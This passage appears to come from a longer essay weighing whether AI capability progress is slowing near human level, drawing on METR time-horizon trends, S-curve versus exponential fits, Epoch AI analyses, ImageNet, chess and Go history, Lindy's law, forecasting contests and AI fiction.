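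The horizon's growth rate is less sensitive to these errors than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more. When METR enlarged its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

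Equal ratios of time can also require unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Longer tasks may include another range where difficulty barely rises with length, in which case horizons would jump with little gain in ability, or a range where it rises steeply, in which case horizons would stall while ability kept rising.

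Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a suite with no room left at 50% success still has plenty at 80% or 95%. The extra room is real but limited. With β at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 95% horizon is a nineteenth, which leaves room for about two more doublings at 80% and four at 95%. A higher success threshold does measure reliability, which matters to anyone who depends on the work.

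METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, as METR acknowledges. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as contrived and the people METR timed as a small, biased sample. METR has also found that AI agents do much worse when people judge their output as a whole than when a program scores it. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also includes work that takes judgment, in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

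### Telling a saturated test from a slowing model

The best way to tell whether the tests or the models have stalled is to compare scores on several tests of different difficulty. If scores level off at about the same height on each test but in different years, with the easiest test first, the tests are probably saturating. If they level off in the same year at very different heights, such as 90%, 60% and 30%, the models themselves have probably slowed. This comparison works only if the models had the same number of attempts and the same budget throughout.

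A test question, like a pass/fail reward, gives the most information when the model has an even chance of success. A plateau at 97% is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, while a plateau at 40% is much stronger if the answer key is sound. But on a 41-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points from random variation, so two successive models with equal scores may well differ in ability.

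Reading the questions that the best models still miss also helps. If models from different companies give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. Epoch AI found errors in its test by having two AI models flag doubtful problems and mathematicians check each one. After such a correction, older models have to be retested before their scores can go on the same graph as those of newer models.

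When no harder test exists, stricter limits can make an old test useful again. An older and a newer model that both score 97% with a million tokens per question may score 45% and 80% with 50,000. That gap would show progress that was hidden when both scores were near the maximum. If the gap stayed near zero at every token limit, that would suggest the newer model is no better at those questions.

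## Whether AI progress has slowed near the human level

A flat score on a test that has run out of hard questions is not evidence that imitation limits AI. Under the ceiling argument, progress should be quick while models catch up with people, then slow near expert level. Since reinforcement learning can raise the limit on tasks with a verifier, the slowdown should be sharpest in work that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a research topic or writing a novel.

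If imitation does not limit how capable models can become, their progress should continue past expert level at the same rate. Any later slowdown should have other causes, such as cost.

### Earlier crossings of the human range

Chess programs took about thirty years to get from club player to world champion. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, played tournament games against people at a rating of very roughly 1500. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2800. The best programs therefore gained some 45 points a year. Lists that rank chess programs by their games against one another now put the best above 3500, a gain of about 25 points a year since Kasparov's defeat. Part of this apparent slowdown comes from a difference in hardware, because Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer and the lists rate programs on ordinary machines.

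Go programs needed about forty years to reach the level of strong amateurs, and then AlphaGo passed every professional in less than two. DeepMind rated the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 at 3,144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol five months later at 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which won sixty online games in a row against top players around the start of 2017, reached 4,858. AlphaGo's rating rose by 110 to 120 points a month both below and above Lee's level, and the gain dropped to about 36 a month only with AlphaGo Zero, which was far stronger than any human player.

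Chess and Go programs relied on search and, in AlphaGo's case, on learning from results, so the ceiling argument never applied to them in full. Image recognition is a fairer test, since those systems learned from labels that people had supplied. In the yearly ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The log-odds in the last column make improvements at different heights comparable:

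| Year | Winner's error rate | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 0.9 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 1.1 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 1.6 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 2.0 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 3.8 |

The researcher Andrej Karpathy labelled 1,500 of the photographs and got 5.1% wrong, a log-odds of 2.9. A second person, with less practice, got 12% wrong on a smaller sample. The winning programs overtook both people between 2013 and 2015 without slowing down, then improved at less than half the earlier rate. Several people had voted on each ImageNet label, so a program that learned to imitate the labels could beat any one person and still run out of things to learn slightly above that person's level. Wrong labels would also begin to limit scores at about that level. The contest ended in 2017, too soon to tell these explanations apart.

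Some language model scores have also passed those of specialists. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best result on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% late in 2025. People with or pursuing doctorates in the relevant subject scored 65% on the larger set from which these questions came. Bengio and colleagues add that the year's gains came largely without bigger training runs.

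### Looking for a change of pace

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether language models had started to improve faster or slower. It used four measures: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that uses the item-response model to put several mathematics tests on one scale, and a similar index for WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. To compare their predictions, it fitted each curve to only the earlier AI models and measured its error on the results of the next six months. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test. It also checked whether dropping a single data point would change which curve predicted best.

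On three of the four measures, progress had sped up. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across them. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they appeared in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

This is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown at the human level, but it fits the weaker claim that imitation alone has a limit that learning from results removes. Epoch AI warns that reasoning models arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so its data cannot show which of them mattered. The choice of curves also made acceleration easier to find than slowdown. Six of the eight could only represent steady or accelerating progress, and none was an S-curve. The two curves that allowed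 a break in the trend would probably still have shown a sharp slowdown.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much.

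### The dispute over METR's curve

Most of the debate over whether AI progress is exponential or follows an S-curve concerns the time horizon, because it has no maximum score that would force the curve to flatten. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates its doubling time separately for different periods, and METR has published several estimates. The last column converts these doubling times into growth per year.

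| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | long-run average | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | latest estimate | 3.6 months | 10 times |

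The table shows no slowdown, though the tasks changed between these estimates, so the rise in speed may be less smooth than it looks. Early in 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but this had not happened by November.

Ge and colleagues reached their much earlier inflection point, June 2025, by minimising a different error. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for a model with a two-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10%, or 12 minutes, then adds 144 to the total, while predicting zero for a two-minute horizon adds only 4. The newest models therefore determine the shape of the curve. Their horizons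 rose in nearly a straight line from September 2024 to November 2025, as in the middle of an S-curve.

The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison is unfair, since METR's curve was not meant to minimise squared error.

By a rough estimate, a model had passed the S-curve's ceiling before the paper appeared. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes according to METR, so the curve should level off at around four hours. METR reported a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the paper's data stopped with a model from November. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, which Faster, Please!'s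 *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes as the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that had to be raised even though it assumed exponential growth. The forecast, made in January, was that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. A month later, Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours.

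Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lists the S-curve paper with two other forecasts he considers premature. Energy forecasters expected year after year that solar power's growth would level out, and the United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. Alexander argues that a curve that must eventually flatten need not do so when someone fits it. His list contains only failures, so it shows little about how often such forecasts fail. Some would have succeeded, such as a 1970s prediction that the airspeed record would stop rising.

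METR and its critics agree that early data barely constrain where an S-curve will level off. METR declines to fit S-curves because small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings. For example, if two S-curves start out on the same exponential but level off at 50 hours and 5,000 hours, then when the exponential reaches one hour, the lower curve is 2% below it and the higher one 0.02%. That difference is far too small to see when the measured horizon of a single model may be off by a factor of two or more. METR concludes that nobody should trust the fitted ceiling, while Ge and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust the exponential. Both are right about short stretches of data, so only later results can settle the disagreement, and so far they have supported METR.

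### Where the newer figures leave the dispute

METR measured its newest time horizons on a new and harder set of tasks, and a model can have a shorter horizon on one set than on another. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and the best public models had one of up to 27 hours on the new tasks in November. That is barely more than one doubling in nine months, compared with the 3.6-month doubling time, but it doesn't show that progress slowed sharply, because the growth rate has to be calculated from models that attempted the same tasks.

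Progress inside the companies may be faster still. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a review in which METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. It saw nothing in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

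Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also noted that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. That argument is ruled out only by results from unreleased models.

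### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander also offers a forecast for people who distrust all models of AI progress, based on Lindy's law. This is the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. For example, a visitor should expect a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago to erupt again fairly soon, but a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt within the hour.

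The arithmetic assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If so, the chance that a trend of age *t* lasts at least another *s* years is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

The trend was seven years old in 2026, counting from 2019, the usual start date for the era of scaling up language models. It has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years and a 7/14, or 50%, chance of lasting seven more.

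That estimate depends on what "about as long again" means. Alexander says that the trend should continue for another seven years on average, but under this formula seven years is the median, and the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. If we instead set the average to seven years and keep the same family of distributions (Pareto), the fraction is squared. The chance of the trend ending within two years becomes 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, nearly double the original estimate, and the median remaining life falls to 2.9 years.

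The start date matters at least as much. Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI found that AI progress changed shape when reasoning models appeared in late 2024. By December 2026 the faster trend was only two and a quarter years old, so the rule gives a 2/4.25, or 47%, chance that it changes again within two years. That change could be a speed-up as easily as a slowdown, so the figure gives little support to predictions of a plateau.

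The rule also leaves out physical and economic limits. At the November doubling time, seven more years would multiply the time horizon by about ten million, from 27 hours to some 140,000 years of full-time work. At the slower rate measured since 2019, the result would be a little over a century of work. Long before the horizon reached 140,000 years, the tasks would be too long to define by any one person's working time. The trend, or the way METR measures it, would have to change.

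Alexander uses the estimate to argue that someone who expects AI to level off below a particular height should either explain the mechanism or accept something like Lindy's law. He doesn't present it as the best available estimate. The ceiling argument is an attempt at such a mechanism, and it includes a height at which progress would stop. But the mechanism applies only to systems that do nothing but imitate, and the leading models have done more than that for years.

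### Steady growth from curves that flatten

A series of methods that each flatten out could keep AI progress going, just as successive engines kept raising the airspeed record. Simple arithmetic shows how smooth the overall curve can look.

If a new method arrived every two years and each one, when mature, multiplied the time horizon by ten, each would contribute an S-curve on a logarithmic scale, with three-quarters of the rise in the two years around its midpoint. Because each method would speed up as the previous one leveled off, the horizon would grow by a factor of between 2.7 and 3.7 every year. With measurements as noisy as METR's, this would be indistinguishable from exponential growth.

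If new methods then stop arriving, growth falls to about 1.6 times a year one year after the last midpoint, and to 1.1 times a year after two. The smooth record beforehand would contain no sign of the slowdown. A long exponential is therefore good evidence that new methods have kept arriving, but weaker evidence that they will continue to.

In the two-curve model by Ge and colleagues, the time horizon is the product of a pretraining curve and a reasoning curve. Multiplying them makes sense because reasoning needs a capable pretrained model to work on. They estimated that the pretraining curve had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and projected that the reasoning curve would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. By November the horizon was doubling faster than before.

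They had allowed for this by predicting a plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen". That makes the claim hard to refute, because any progress past the predicted plateau can be credited to a breakthrough.

Pretraining does seem to be improving again after a long stall. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses a graph OpenAI published of the pretraining loss of its successive models. The loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the models' abilities grew enormously, and then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. This suggests that later training drove progress while pretraining stalled. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way, and it admits that it had little held-out text to test on.

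Aircraft speed records show how such a sequence can end. Ramjets reached a top speed of about 3,500 kilometres an hour, a record that has stood for half a century. Faster aircraft were physically possible, but no government or company wanted one enough to pay for it. AI differs for now because demand for better models is strong and companies can redirect large research staffs if one method stops producing gains. Whether that will be enough depends on whether another method is within reach.

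Readers debated this question under a follow-up post at Astral Codex Ten. Some argued that the missing ability is continual learning. Current models stop changing once their developers release them, whereas a new employee keeps learning from experience. Several readers discussed an argument by Steve Byrnes that no amount of further training can turn an imitator into a continual learner, so a different design would have to replace it. Others answered that companies have had little reason to pursue continual learning, since they replace their models every few months, and would work on it seriously if ordinary scaling stalled.

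One reader pointed out that the first version of a new method might be of little use. If a person needs to see a task five or ten times, a system that learns a hundred times more slowly needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, which is more than anyone would give. A new method can therefore exist for years before it affects a graph of AI progress. In the example above, if new methods came every four years instead of every two, average growth would fall from about tenfold every two years to about tenfold every four.

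### Work that is slow or hard to check

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with a verifier, where both views now expect progress to continue. The ceiling argument is most likely to hold on tasks without one.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. On the judgment tasks in its November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar at designing AI evaluations, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it, though its staff still did not find the designs useful. These ratings show improvement from a low level rather than a plateau, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard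 to establish.

The most detailed figures on everyday work come from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses these figures to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

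The published success rates allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, agents at OpenAI went from completing 23% to 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of those of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Putting these four numbers into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives the following horizons:

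| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the trend on METR's own tasks, although the horizon itself is far shorter. The 80% horizon has barely increased. Its values are uncertain because they are extrapolated from longer tasks, but they suggest that Naam is right about reliability but not about progress on real work being slow in general. Agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing a persistent share of short ones, perhaps because some of those tasks were ambiguous or the agents' tools broke.

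Two further differences complicate the comparison with benchmarks. METR times people who are new to a task, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the project and would finish faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task. Naam mentions estimates that this effect is as large as tenfold. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they presumably hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

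Forecasts can be verified, but only weeks or months later, when the outcome is known. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. In the spring of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. A year later, the gap had almost closed. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it was 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

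Forecasting bots that quickly catch up with professionals and then tie them for two rounds in a row fit the slowdown that the ceiling argument predicts, but the questions themselves would produce the same pattern. Much of the future is unpredictable, so forecasters who are already good have little room to improve. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 65% by so little on a logarithmic score that it takes about 1,400 such questions to tell them apart reliably. A bot slightly better than the professionals would therefore appear tied with them for a long time. Developers also don't have to wait for new events to resolve, because they can test models on past questions, as long as the models haven't seen the outcomes.

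Fiction has no verifier, and readers disagree about how well AI writes it. In late November 2026, a month in which AI settled famous mathematical problems, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that AI systems were still "remarkably bad" at writing. An Astral Codex Ten reader argued that good jokes and worthwhile stories are "systematically absent" from language models because they require a jump outside the established pattern. Another reader, who was writing about a fictional society, disagreed. After this reader described the society and its theory of souls to a chatbot, it pointed out that by this theory the heroine was literally not her parents' child, which opened up a conflict with them. The reader had already thought of this but found the insight satisfying, though every other model they had tried had been useless.

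Opinions like these can't be plotted, so nobody knows whether the quality of AI fiction has levelled off, is rising slowly or started from far behind. There is reason to expect imitation to work less well in fiction than in chess, though. Choosing the most popular chess move usually improves play because it removes scattered mistakes, but choosing the most popular next phrase in a story removes what is unusual about each writer and leaves cliché. Training on human ratings could compensate only if the raters rewarded originality, and a rater who reads two openings side by side for a minute may well prefer the smoother one. Imitation can therefore make a model better than the average chess player but leave it worse than a good novelist, and fiction has no equivalent of a proof checker to train it further.
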